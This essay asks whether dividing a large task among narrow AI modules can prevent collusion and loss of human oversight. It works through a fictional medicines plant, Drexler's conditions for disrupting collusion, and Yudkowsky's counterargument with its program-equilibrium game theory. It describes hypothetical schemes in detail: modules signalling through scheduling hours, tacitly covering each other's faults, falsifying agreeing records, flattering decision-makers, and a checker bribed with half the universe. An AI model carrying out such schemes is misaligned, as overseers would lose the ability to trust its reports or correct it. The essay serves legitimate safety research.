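# Can Many Narrow AI Modules Run a Large Task Without Colluding or Escaping Oversight?

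## What it means to divide a large task among narrow AI modules

An organisation that wants AI to run a large task, even a whole industry, can give all of it to one system, or divide it among many systems and fix in advance what each may send to the others. The choice affects both safety and cost. A single system that plans and does everything needs wide knowledge and wide permissions, so if its makers have misjudged it, the error affects the whole operation. Using many smaller systems gives people more places to look and to intervene, but also more to keep track of, and the systems might work together in ways nobody intended. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI in general as a collection of services. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) highlighted that each service has limited resources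 and a short-term goal, yet the services together can be very competent.

A module is an AI system that does one bounded part of a larger task. Suppose six modules run a company that makes medicines.

| Module | What it works out | A typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | How much of each medicine customers will order | 3.9 million packs of a blood-pressure tablet, January to March |
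| Process design | Ingredients, temperatures, mixing and drying times | Dry the granules at 55 °C for 40 minutes |
| Scheduling | Which batch runs on which machine, and when | Batch 412 on press 2, Tuesday at 14:00 |
| Purchasing | What to buy, from whom, by what date | 600 kg of lactose from supplier 7 by 3 February |
| Quality inspection | Whether the tablets meet the specification | Accept, reject or undecided |
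| Maintenance | Which machines need work | Press 2 unavailable Tuesday, 06:00 to 14:00 |

The alternative is a single broad AI agent that reads the sales figures, writes the recipes, books the machines, places the orders, examines the tablets and calls in the fitters, with access to everything those jobs require. Such an agent could notice that a late delivery of lactose, a worn press and a dip in demand together make this a good week to close a production line. Six modules would miss that unless the designers had foreseen the need to combine those three facts.

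The company is fictional, but engineers are already testing the options it faces. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, simulated a factory with six stations and gave each station its own agent, built on a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots). They ran nine production challenges under three arrangements: one agent directing the others, the agents dealing with each other as equals, and a single agent doing everything. Agents in all three arrangements diagnosed faults without any programmed failure handling. This is decent evidence that all three designs run, but little evidence about how they would work in a whole company. Still, the tasks agents get in industry already look a lot like those in the table. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) sorts industrial agents into research and development,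 manufacturing, testing, management and maintenance. Work on manufacturing is still a "small but rapidly growing" part of the literature, according to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026).

### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call an AI system narrow may mean that it can do little, knows little, or is allowed to do little. A module can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

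The inspection module could be a small image classifier that can only sort photographs of tablets. But if the company connects its output directly to the warehouse, so that "accept" ships the batch, the module has one of the broadest permissions in the plant despite its narrow skill.

The scheduling module may well be the reverse. *DScheLLM* (2026) describes a scheduler made by fine-tuning an LLM, that is, by training a general model further on one job. The job is narrow, but the underlying model had already learned from a vast range of text, and there is no obvious reason why training on scheduling would remove its ability to write programs or draft a persuasive letter. The company can still keep the module's permissions narrow by letting it write only to the production calendar.

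Knowledge has two sources, which complicates things. A module has whatever it learned in training, plus whatever arrives with each request. The process design module might have a doctoral chemist's grasp of crystallisation and yet receive no information about the company, the price of the medicine or the existence of the other five modules. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay from 2025, Drexler treats this as ordinary good practice: developers give each system the information relevant to its task and often leave out the general circumstances. Leaving facts out of a request is easy. Taking them out of a trained model is harder, and a capable module may infer some of what is missing. (A request for a recipe that yields four million packs of a blood-pressure tablet gives away a fair amount about who is asking.)

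Permissions are the part that engineers control most directly. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a system in which LLMs propose changes to the controls of machines that process long rolls of flexible material. Every proposal has to pass a test in simulation before it reaches the machine, and people keep oversight. The model cannot change the machine on its own, however much skill or knowledge it has.

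Medicines regulators have so far limited AI differently. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule from an international body of medicines inspectorates, allows for several models that each automate one step of production. For critical uses, those with a direct impact on patients, product quality or data, it accepts only models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input, which rules out LLMs. Under the draft, the company could use its image classifier for inspection, and it could use an LLM to forecast demand if a qualified person were responsible for the output. An LLM that designs processes would probably count as critical once its recipes reached the production line. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft never uses the word "agent", so inspectors would have to classify an agent by its properties.

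The exclusion of LLMs may not last. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in the summer of 2026 on safeguards that might allow their use. In the announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked the experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

### What passes between the modules

An interface is a fixed set of rules for what one module may send to another and in what form. In the plant, the maintenance module can send the scheduling module only one kind of message, with four fields: a machine (one of 40), a starting hour within the next fourteen days, a length from 1 to 24 hours, and a reason from a list of six. This is called human-designed information because people chose the fields, their meanings and the permitted values before the system ran. There are 40 × 336 × 24 × 6 = 1,935,360 possible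 messages, so each carries at most about 21 bits, and an engineer can read any of them and know what it means. If the designers add a box for free-text remarks, the number of possible messages becomes vastly larger, and an engineer no longer determines what a remark means.

Even a message limited to twenty-one bits can carry a signal the designers did not intend. When two starting hours would work equally well, for example, the choice between them can carry such a signal. An unintended channel is any path by which modules can affect one another that the designers did not mean as communication. Besides the spare capacity in permitted messages, the plant has many possible channels, such as the time a message arrives or a stock database that several modules read and write.

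The system also needs an orchestrator, the component that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In the plant, it takes a target that the directors have approved, 3.9 million packs by the end of March, and turns it into requests for a recipe, a purchasing plan and a calendar. The orchestrator could be an ordinary program, a human planner or another AI system. The last option calls for some caution, because an AI orchestrator that sees every module's output and can instruct all of them has most of the knowledge and permissions of the single broad agent. Dividing the task into modules then protects people less than it appears to.

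A stateless module keeps no memory from one request to the next. The inspection module, for example, judges each photograph without any record of the one before it. Drexler calls such decisions "history-blind" and expects them wherever people apply a fixed model to a series of separate problems. But a fixed model can still carry information between requests if it can read notes it wrote earlier. The PIC/S draft's requirement that a model's parameters stay frozen does not by itself prevent this.

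Some tasks require information from earlier requests. The scheduling module has to know what is already on the calendar, so the company keeps the calendar in a database and supplies it with each request. The advantage is that people can inspect this stored memory. But the module could still use it to leave itself a message, by writing to the calendar one day and reading it the next.

### Coordination, collusion and shared mistakes

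The maintenance module reports that press 2 will be out of use on Tuesday morning, and the scheduling module moves a batch to the afternoon. This is intended coordination because the modules act together, through a channel people built, towards an aim people set.

Collusion is joint action by AI systems that serves an aim their overseers did not set and would reject. Suppose the company scores both the scheduling module and the inspection module partly on whether deliveries leave on time. The scheduling module begins to give late batches an odd-numbered starting hour, and the inspection module, which receives the hour in the batch record, accepts borderline tablets whenever the hour is odd. This is explicit collusion because the scheduling module sends a signal that both modules interpret the same way. It requires a fairly capable inspection module. A small image classifier that receives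 only photographs cannot take part, which is one advantage of using narrow modules.

Modules can collude tacitly, without sending each other any signal. The term "tacit collusion" comes from economics, where rival firms may keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. In the plant, the inspection camera needs recalibrating every month, which stops the line for four hours and lowers the scores of both the maintenance module and the inspection module. So the maintenance module keeps postponing the work, and the inspection module keeps rating its own blurred images "adequate". Each module benefits only as long as the other continues. Neither module proposes the arrangement, and an auditor who read every message would find only permitted values in permitted fields. To detect the collusion, the auditor would have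 to compare the ratings with the images or with complaints from pharmacies. The inspection module could also end the arrangement by sending "poor". A module that refuses to join a collusive group, or reports it, is called a defector.

Correlated error looks like collusion from outside but involves no aim. Similar models tend to make the same choices and mistakes. If the company builds process design and quality inspection on the same LLM, both may lack the same fact about how heat changes a drug's crystal form. One module then sets the dryer too hot, and the other omits the test that would reveal the damage. Suppose each module overlooks a given hazard one time in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both overlook it one time in ten thousand. If they always fail together, both overlook it one time in a hundred, and the second module adds nothing as a check.

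An error that spreads from one module to others is a different problem from a gap in knowledge that modules share. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) raises the problem of spreading errors in drug research, where a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision. In the plant, the forecasting module might add an extra zero to its forecast. The purchasing module would then order ten times too much lactose, and the scheduling module would fill every press for a year. Only the forecasting module has made a mistake, and a limit on the forecast field would probably stop the damage. That limit wouldn't help if two modules had the same gap in their knowledge of chemistry. To deal with that, the company would need models that differ from each other.

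### Two ways to lose oversight

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, correct it and stop it. In the plant, this is mainly the quality unit's job. Its staff read the batch records, judge whether a recipe change is sound, and can overrule the calendar or halt a line. Staff can lose one of these abilities and keep the rest. For example, a reviewer may be able to open every record but be unable to tell a good recipe from a bad one.

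Modules can undermine oversight by acting together. The inspection module could accept bad tablets while the maintenance module leaves the matching faults out of its log, so that staff study false records that agree with each other. Separating the modules is supposed to prevent this, but separation can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate.

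The other way requires no misconduct by any module. Imagine that every message in the plant is true and every module does its job well. The calendar changes four hundred times a day, the purchasing module commits money based on each change, and the process design module adjusts recipes to suit whatever arrives. Staff could check any single decision, but nobody can check them all or fully explain their combined effect. After a few years, the planners who could run the plant by hand have left. The stop button still works, but nobody dares to press it because switching the system off would mean a shortage of blood-pressure tablets.

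The people in charge of a task can stop judging what they sign even when no AI systems collude, as happened at a Michigan drug maker. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to the firm, the US Food and Drug Administration objected that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing them. The firm had also skipped process validation, the legally required proof that a production process works reliably, and said the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, so the firm was poorly run in other ways too.

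The FDA's remedy was to require an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear whatever an AI agent produces. The PIC/S draft similarly says that a person may need to review every output of a model that has had less testing. This is feasible for a few dozen specifications a month, but not for a camera that judges thousands of tablets a minute or for four hundred calendar changes a day. A module that reports collusion would not help either, because a system can produce more than its overseers can review without any modules colluding.

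These worries have led to three views of divided systems. Drexler thinks designers can arrange roles, information and communication so that collusion fails, even among very capable systems. Others think sufficiently capable systems will find a way to cooperate however people divide them. The third view is that collusion is irrelevant, because people can lose control of a system even when every part behaves as intended. The disagreements are about whether a divided system can do the work of a single agent, whether a capable module stays narrow, whether modules would have any reason to collude, and whether designers can confine modules to the information that people chose.

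## The case that divided systems can be kept from colluding

*Reframing Superintelligence*, which Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, claims that nobody has to build a very intelligent agent with its own goals to get the benefits people expect from one. Studies of advanced AI at the time typically started by assuming such an agent, which would make plans and carry them out. Under that assumption, dividing a task among modules is a way to restrain dangerous agents that somebody has already built.

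### General ability without a general agent

An AI service does one kind of task on request, such as translating a page or designing a valve. In Drexler's services model, a collection of services has general intelligence as a whole if it can also produce new services. Suppose the medicines plant needs packaging that small children can't open, and none of its six modules designs packaging. The managers describe what they want to a development service, which asks them questions, suggests a design, trains and tests a model, and delivers a seventh module. The plant gains a new ability without any change to the six existing modules, and the development service takes no part in running the plant.

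The same model gives an account of fast progress. Many people had expected AI to take off once an agent learned to rewrite itself. Drexler points out that AI research consists of tasks that people do. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over those too, and the better tools that result will speed up the next round. The improvement happens across many tools and laboratories, with no self-modifying system at the centre. Agents are then one product among the many that services can supply. Someone who wants an agent can order one, but progress doesn't depend on it. (This isn't entirely comforting, and Drexler doesn't pretend it is: the same services would make a dangerous agent easier to build.)

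The case depends heavily on the claim that a highly intelligent system need not have long-term goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Drexler uses it to argue that a brilliant system could have a goal that ends when it has translated one sentence, though the thesis is usually taken as a warning that such a system could have a terrible goal. Google's translation system already has a short-term goal of this kind, and a deep knowledge of chemistry and history would make it a better translator without giving it longer-term goals. An agent with long-term goals has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, since both help it achieve almost any goal. But a system whose task lasts a minute gains nothing from either, and training that penalises wasted effort should discourage both.

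That shows a capable system can have a bounded goal, but not that training on bounded tasks will reliably produce one, and LLMs made the question harder. In *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler granted that an LLM can easily play a deceptive or power-seeking agent, partly because its training data include so many stories about AI seizing power. He proposed giving the model a limited role, with set inputs, a set range of actions and no memory beyond the task. The scheduling module then only has to behave well when it receives orders, machine times and delivery dates, whereas a public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types into it. Drexler noted that developers could easily undo some of these limits by adding long-term memory, as many have since done.

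### What helps collusion and what disrupts it

In section 20 of the report, Drexler sets aside the reassurance about goals and treats every component as an actor that might deceive people, alone or with others. He assumes that developers can build systems that answer questions at a superhuman level, and that they can control what information reaches them in training and in use. He then looks for conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence.

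The 2019 list has five pairs of conditions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a pair on communication and matches all six to habits engineers already have. The idea is older than both texts. Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged its publication around 1990.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary reason to build it the second way |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Competing systems produce better answers |
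| Part of the group is enough | One defector ruins the scheme | Varied critics catch poor answers |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
| Any participant can reach any other | Information flows through few channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions, mostly out of sight | A fixed model gives stable results |
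| Everyone knows that these circumstances hold | Participants lack that shared knowledge | Each system gets only what its task requires |

The first two rows belong together. The plant has six modules, but the tacit arrangement over the inspection camera needed only two of them, maintenance and inspection. Adding twenty modules that never see a tablet would not have made it harder. The difficulty depends on how many modules must join for a scheme to work, and designers can raise that number by giving several critics the power to stop a batch. Suppose the plant buys three inspection modules and ships a batch only when all three accept it. A scheme to ship bad tablets now needs all three, and one honest rejection sends the batch to the quality unit. This arrangement also causes more false alarms. If each inspector wrongly rejects 2 good batches in 100, and they err independently, the plant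 holds back almost 6 good batches in 100. Staff also have to take a lone rejection seriously, which gets harder after dozens of false alarms.

The third condition calls for inspectors with different histories and opposed aims, because three copies of one inspector would add little. The plant could buy its inspectors from three developers and score each on the defects it finds that the others miss. It should also stop scoring inspection on punctual deliveries. In both collusive schemes imagined for the plant, the company's own scoring created the shared interest. Changing the scoring is easy and should work on modules whose aims come from those scores, but it would do less about an aim that two models had both picked up in earlier training.

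Six modules could have thirty one-way links between them, but the plant could probably run on eight or nine, and its designers wouldn't have to watch the links they left out. They could also limit what the modules share. In the odd-hour scheme, the scheduling module sent its signal through the batch record. The designers could remove the starting hour from the inspection module's copy, since inspecting a tablet doesn't require knowing what time of day it was made.

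The fifth condition comes from elementary game theory. Selfish players find it easier to cooperate when they meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other next time. A player who decides once, without seeing what the others did, can't make such a bargain. The stateless inspection module fits this condition well, but the maintenance module doesn't, because it has to know when somebody last recalibrated the camera. *Role Architectures* recommends keeping any stored memory in a form that people can interpret and audit, but warns that this may reduce capability. A simpler option for the camera is an ordinary program that stops the line for recalibration on the first of every month, so that neither module makes the decision.

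A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Two modules that would both gain from a scheme may not start it if neither can be confident that the other has understood it. The quality unit could exploit this by slipping photographs of known bad tablets in among the real ones and concealing how many other inspectors see each picture. An inspector that accepts a bad tablet then can't tell whether it is helping an accomplice or failing a test.

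A very capable system might work all of this out from very little information. In a footnote, Drexler considers the worst case, in which superintelligent systems, though almost isolated, infer that others like them exist and all reason their way to collusion. He replies that such systems would also infer that systems *unlike* them exist, including judges and competitors, and would recognise that deception was risky or infeasible. This reply relies on the modules knowing roughly how the whole system works, whereas the sixth condition relies on their ignorance. Both can hold if modules know that critics exist but not which ones are checking them, much as drivers slow down when they know there is a speed camera somewhere on the road. But the reply also requires some critics that would refuse to collude, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent opponent of the argument, doubts that people could arrange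 this among systems much cleverer than themselves.

The claim that engineers would build this way anyway holds better for some rows of the table than for others. Independent auditors are ordinary practice, and so is giving people access only to what they need. But cost discourages diversity. *Role Architectures* points out that a new role may require only a new prompt, so one general model can fill every position in a system. This makes division inexpensive, but a plant that fills nine roles with one model has nine participants with the same history. The prompts can give them opposed jobs, but it is disputed whether that would stop copies of one model from siding with each other.

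Drexler also wrote the conditions with question-answering systems in mind. Such a system stops once it has answered a question, so it can easily meet the conditions of one-off decisions and sparse links. But the modules running a plant work all year and react to each other's decisions, many of which are visible in shared records. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* extends the argument to larger tasks by allowing an answer to be a plan. This covers modules that propose or criticise plans, but it applies less well to modules that carry them out.

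### Where people decide

Drexler divides a large project into four kinds of work, roughly as human organisations already do: proposing plans, choosing among them, executing them and overseeing the result. Suppose the plant's directors want to make a third more blood-pressure tablets within two years. Several generative models compete to propose ways to do this, such as adding a fourth press or speeding up drying, and to criticise each other's proposals. The directors choose a plan with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems and explain the options. Specialised modules carry out the plan in pieces, each with a budget and a deadline. Other systems check spending, progress and compliance with medicines rules, and report to the directors, who can change the plan.

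So people decide when they pick a plan and again when the reports give them reason to revise it, but they don't approve each delivery of lactose. Drexler expects AI to take over fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because speed matters so much there. Strategy leaves people more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest an excellent option, so people should lose little by making the choice themselves. This seems right for a new press, which a board can discuss for a month. It is less clear for the four hundred calendar changes a day, which aren't strategic individually but may together determine what the plant produces.

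One advantage of dividing the work is that people can see the plans, because competing models have to submit them before anyone can choose between them. By contrast, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes the usual model of a single powerful agent as one in which plans are internal to the agent, possibly uninterpretable and in effect secret. Drexler also thinks that visible plans remove much of the worry about corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, because any sensible plan already includes arrangements for revising the plan. That reasoning holds for the plan, but less obviously for a module that has its own reasons to keep doing what it is doing, which is why the case depends so heavily on tasks staying bounded.

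The directors also depend on their advisers. Suppose a plan would earn the plant €2 million if the directors adopted it, and they would adopt it with 40% probability after an honest account and 90% probability after a flattering one. An adviser trained to maximise actual earnings can expect 0.4 × €2 million = €0.8 million from honesty and €1.8 million from flattery. Drexler proposes training the adviser instead on the plan's value *given that* the directors adopt it. That value is €2 million in both cases, so the adviser gains nothing from flattery. Drexler acknowledges that advisers competing for customers would still have a motive to manipulate, since the ones that say what customers like to hear may win.

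This approach doesn't require perfect components. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler assumes models that usually do about what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes, and he asks designers to keep the stakes of any one proposal or action low. The plant would therefore try its faster dryer on one line for a month before changing the others.

Drexler's 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* restates this architecture and finds that AI development has moved towards it, with many-component systems now dominant and orchestration central. That is fair, but a system can have many components and still meet most of the conditions that help collusion. Ten copies of one model that write freely to each other and remember everything would be such a system. The essay also describes problems that the architecture does not solve, including systems that exploit flaws in how people score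 them and systems that only appear to share people's aims. Drexler classes these as problems of engineering and governance, and denies that they follow inevitably from high capability.

### What an existence claim can prove

Drexler claims that there is at least one useful arrangement of very capable, untrusted AI systems that does not collude. Anyone who rejects divided systems on principle is claiming that any set of sufficiently capable systems will collude, however its designers arrange it, unless somebody has first made their aims safe. One counterexample would refute that claim, so Drexler doesn't have to show that most divided systems are safe, and a convincing story about one that colludes does not refute the argument.

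This challenges the claim that collusion is inevitable, which people had used to dismiss a family of proposals in which AI systems check each other's work. Drexler quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who observed in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion made many implicit assumptions and that nobody had yet set it out explicitly enough to assess.

But Drexler has not produced the example either. The six conditions make it plausible that one exists, by analogy with auditors and competitors and with some support from game theory, but they are not a worked design with a proof that its parts won't collude. Drexler needs a single design that blocks every collusive scheme its modules could find, including those no designer has thought of. This is a stronger claim than that every scheme can be blocked by some design, which is fairly easy to believe. The plant's designers, for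 example, blocked the odd-hour signal by deleting a field. The conditions are meant to achieve the stronger result, since most of them weaken the modules' reasons to cooperate at all, whatever signal they might use. How much they weaken those reasons depends on the actual models, and arguments about what is possible can't settle it.

Even if someone proved that such designs exist, we would not know how common they are. If one design in a thousand resisted collusion and the rest did equally well in tests, Drexler would be right that collusion can be prevented, but the typical plant would still be at risk of it. To avoid that risk, a company would have to identify the resistant design and choose it over cheaper ones that look much the same.

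Drexler's best-known conclusion depends on this. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes aligning superintelligent AI entities, that is, making their aims match human purposes, as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety. Alignment isn't sufficient because an incompetent or malicious person could still build something dangerous, which is true regardless of the existence claim. It isn't necessary if people can get the same work from a structure of systems they don't trust, but that argument is only as strong as the existence claim is for systems people can actually build. Drexler still calls progress in alignment extraordinarily important. The structure itself uses that progress, because imperfectly aligned critics can still expose a good deal of deception.

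### Building the limits in

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026) that developers should choose some limits on AI systems deliberately instead of treating every limit as an obstacle. They call an agent bounded when a constraint on its information, architecture, resources or possible actions keeps it from fully achieving a given set of goals. A calculator, for example, is bounded with respect to proving theorems, even though it is close to perfect at arithmetic.

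The right limit on an agent depends on how the agent works. For example, a chess player that looks up stored positions improves with more memory but not with extra thinking time, while one that calculates ahead does benefit from thinking time. Limits can be hard, such as a ban on outside communication or a fixed budget of computation, or soft, such as a penalty in training for causing side effects.

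Hyland and colleagues go further than Drexler here, because they want to restrict modules' abilities as well as their permissions. Drexler accepts a module with almost any knowledge as long as its task is bounded, and he expects developers to divide expertise among modules for efficiency, not to restrict what any part can do. A process design module of Drexler's kind might be skilled at persuasion but have no occasion to use it, while under Hyland and colleagues' approach, developers would try to leave that skill out.

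They would also give each module something like a contract, which states what inputs the module accepts, what it returns, which tools and data it may use, and how others can verify its output. The contract would include typed interfaces, such as the one that limits the maintenance module to its four-field message, and provenance records, which show where each piece of information came from. Auditors can then test each module against its contract, and people can log or stop messages at each handover between modules.

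One of their examples also applies to the plant. They warn against any agent that has private data, reads untrusted material from the web and can communicate freely with the outside, because hostile text could contain instructions to send the data out. A purchasing module would meet all three conditions if it knew the company's secret price limits, read suppliers' emails and wrote the replies. The company could instead have one module turn each email into a price, a quantity and a date. A second module, which knows the limits but never sees the emails, would then pick an offer, and an ordinary program would send the order.

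Their claim about collusion is more modest than Drexler's. They treat it as a familiar institutional problem, like regulatory capture and the manipulation of reputations, and propose to watch for it in the messages between modules. They argue that division turns the risk into one that people have more experience managing, since societies have run firms and markets for centuries but have hardly any practice in steering one enormous model. They admit that the interactions of many limited agents may be harder to predict than the behaviour of one. The comparison with firms helps in thinking about audits and incentives, but the members of human institutions can't copy themselves and don't share a training history.

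Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded system delivers less general ability for the same amount of computation, and that coordinating specialists can cancel out the efficiency gained by using them. Open-ended research may be hard to divide among modules, and an orchestrator with unlimited access would bring back the single broad agent. Some useful skills are also hard to separate from dangerous ones, since a module that is good at planning can also plan harm. They propose separating planning from execution and proposal from approval, so that a module with a dangerous skill lacks the authority to use it.

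The paper presents a position and a research agenda but no experiments, and it leaves a large gap. Existing theories explain why an agent with limited resources might accept a worse result, but a developer can't use them to determine which limits would produce a chosen set of abilities. The usual methods for shrinking a model are designed to preserve its abilities while saving computation, which is nearly the opposite of what a developer would need here. There is no established way to make a process design module that can plan a chemical synthesis but not a deception.

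## The case that capable systems will cooperate however they are divided

A module that can plan a deception still needs the other modules to cooperate, or at least not report it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable modules to do so under any arrangement people could devise. He made this argument twice in 2022, in a long list of reasons to think advanced AI will be lethal and in an online exchange with Drexler.

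### A bargain that people can't join

Designers might run 20 AI systems, each far cleverer than any person and each with an aim that people don't share, and arrange the rewards so that every system does better by reporting the others than by covering for them. People stay in control if all 20 report each other, but every system would prefer that all 20 cover for each other, because they could then get free of people and divide the gains. The designers expect mutual reporting because the incentives favor it. But the systems can see that too, and can see that they would all lose by it. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect them to accept that outcome. The designers would have to foresee every way the systems could avoid it, since the systems need only one.

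Systems could cooperate without exchanging messages. Each would consider which other systems it might plausibly be dealing with, work out how they would reason, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Drexler's conditions for disrupting collusion include sparse links and one-off decisions, which limit what systems can exchange and remember. These would do little to prevent this kind of cooperation, because it relies on what each system can work out alone.

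Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't offer the systems a better deal, because such a bargain requires each party to predict whether the others will keep it. Very capable systems might do this by reasoning about each other's code, but people can't reason reliably about the code of something much smarter than themselves. If they could, they wouldn't need 20 systems watching each other, because they could make a deal with one system or build one they knew would cooperate.

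In an example from Yudkowsky's list, one system designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. People assign a second system to check the designs, but it secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the designs. It doesn't need to know the checker's goal, since half a universe is useful for nearly any purpose. The checker does have to verify the commitment, and Yudkowsky grants that a human-level intelligence couldn't. The argument is therefore about systems well beyond human level and doesn't imply that an ordinary scheduling module would behave this way.

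### Two inspectors who could report each other

The theory behind the argument starts with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two inspection modules, A and B, have both been careless, and each can report the other or stay silent. The table gives A's payoff and then B's, using the numbers from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016).

| | B stays silent | B reports |
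|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A reports** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 by reporting and 2 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. Reporting is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both report and get 1 each, although mutual silence would have given them 2 each. Mutual reporting is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player could gain by changing its own choice. Game theorists name these choices by their effect on the other player, so silence is "cooperating" and reporting is "defecting". The plant's quality unit wants the inspectors to defect, because cooperation between them is collusion.

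If A and B are exact copies with identical inputs and no randomness, they will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives A a reason to stay silent. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only the effects of its choice, and since A's choice has no effect on B, A should report. Under rival theories, A should choose as though it were settling both answers at once. Yudkowsky has long favoured a theory of this kind.

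A and B don't have to match perfectly. If B makes the same choice as A with probability *p*, and A treats its own choice as evidence about B's, A's expected payoff is 2*p* from silence and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* from reporting. Silence is better once *p* is above three quarters. How a trained model would reason about this and how alike two models are are both empirical questions.

### Programs that read each other

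Cooperation can also be stable between players who reason in the ordinary causal way, if they can see enough of each other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. As Oesterheld (2018) recounts in *Robust program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both then get 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

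This only works if the two programs have identical source code. Critch points out that if a programmer adds a stray comment to one of them, the two will defect against each other. Critch therefore studied FairBot, a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. They might seem bound to get stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other, and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked all got the answer wrong at first. Call the statement that both cooperate *p*. If a short enough proof of *p* exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, making *p* true. This follows from their code, so the proof system can prove the sentence "if *p* has a proof, then *p*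 is true". By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove such a sentence can also prove *p*, so the proof exists and both programs find it. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which real programs need. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano wrote with four colleagues, had already shown such cooperation between idealised programs that can't be exploited, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

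However, a small change to a program's rule can reverse the result. A program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its own copy, by the same logic that leads FairBot to cooperate with its copy, even though one might expect it to be friendlier than FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give this sort of reversal as a reason to distrust intuition about even a single game between such programs. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because programs that read each other's code won't necessarily cooperate, but their designers may not be able to tell beforehand which ones will.

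Oesterheld designed a program that doesn't need proofs. It cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When it meets its own copy, each simulated copy may start another simulation, but the chain ends after 19 simulations on average, when one of the programs cooperates immediately. Each program up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects would get 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 on average, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

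Programs that simulate each other can sustain more outcomes when they share random numbers. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, proved that without shared random numbers, such programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Designers could withhold a common source of randomness from modules, but this wouldn't prevent the simplest kind of collusion, because the two programs above cooperate without one.

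### How much a module would have to know

All these programs have full access to each other's code, but the plant's modules don't. The maintenance module can send the scheduling module about 21 bits at a time, while a large model's parameters take up many gigabytes. But cooperation may not require full access. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players see only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are from each other, and each cooperates if that number is below a threshold it has chosen.

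In one of its examples, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it cooperates only 80% of the time, partly because its threshold is lower and partly because the gap is wider. It gains 0.2 from defecting more often. But the wider gap also makes the other player cooperate only 90% of the time, so the first player loses 0.3 and ends up worse off than if it had kept its threshold at 1.

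The number could come simply from knowing that both players came from the same code base. But in the experiments, neural networks that started from random settings and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only after they had first been trained to cooperate with copies and defect against strangers.

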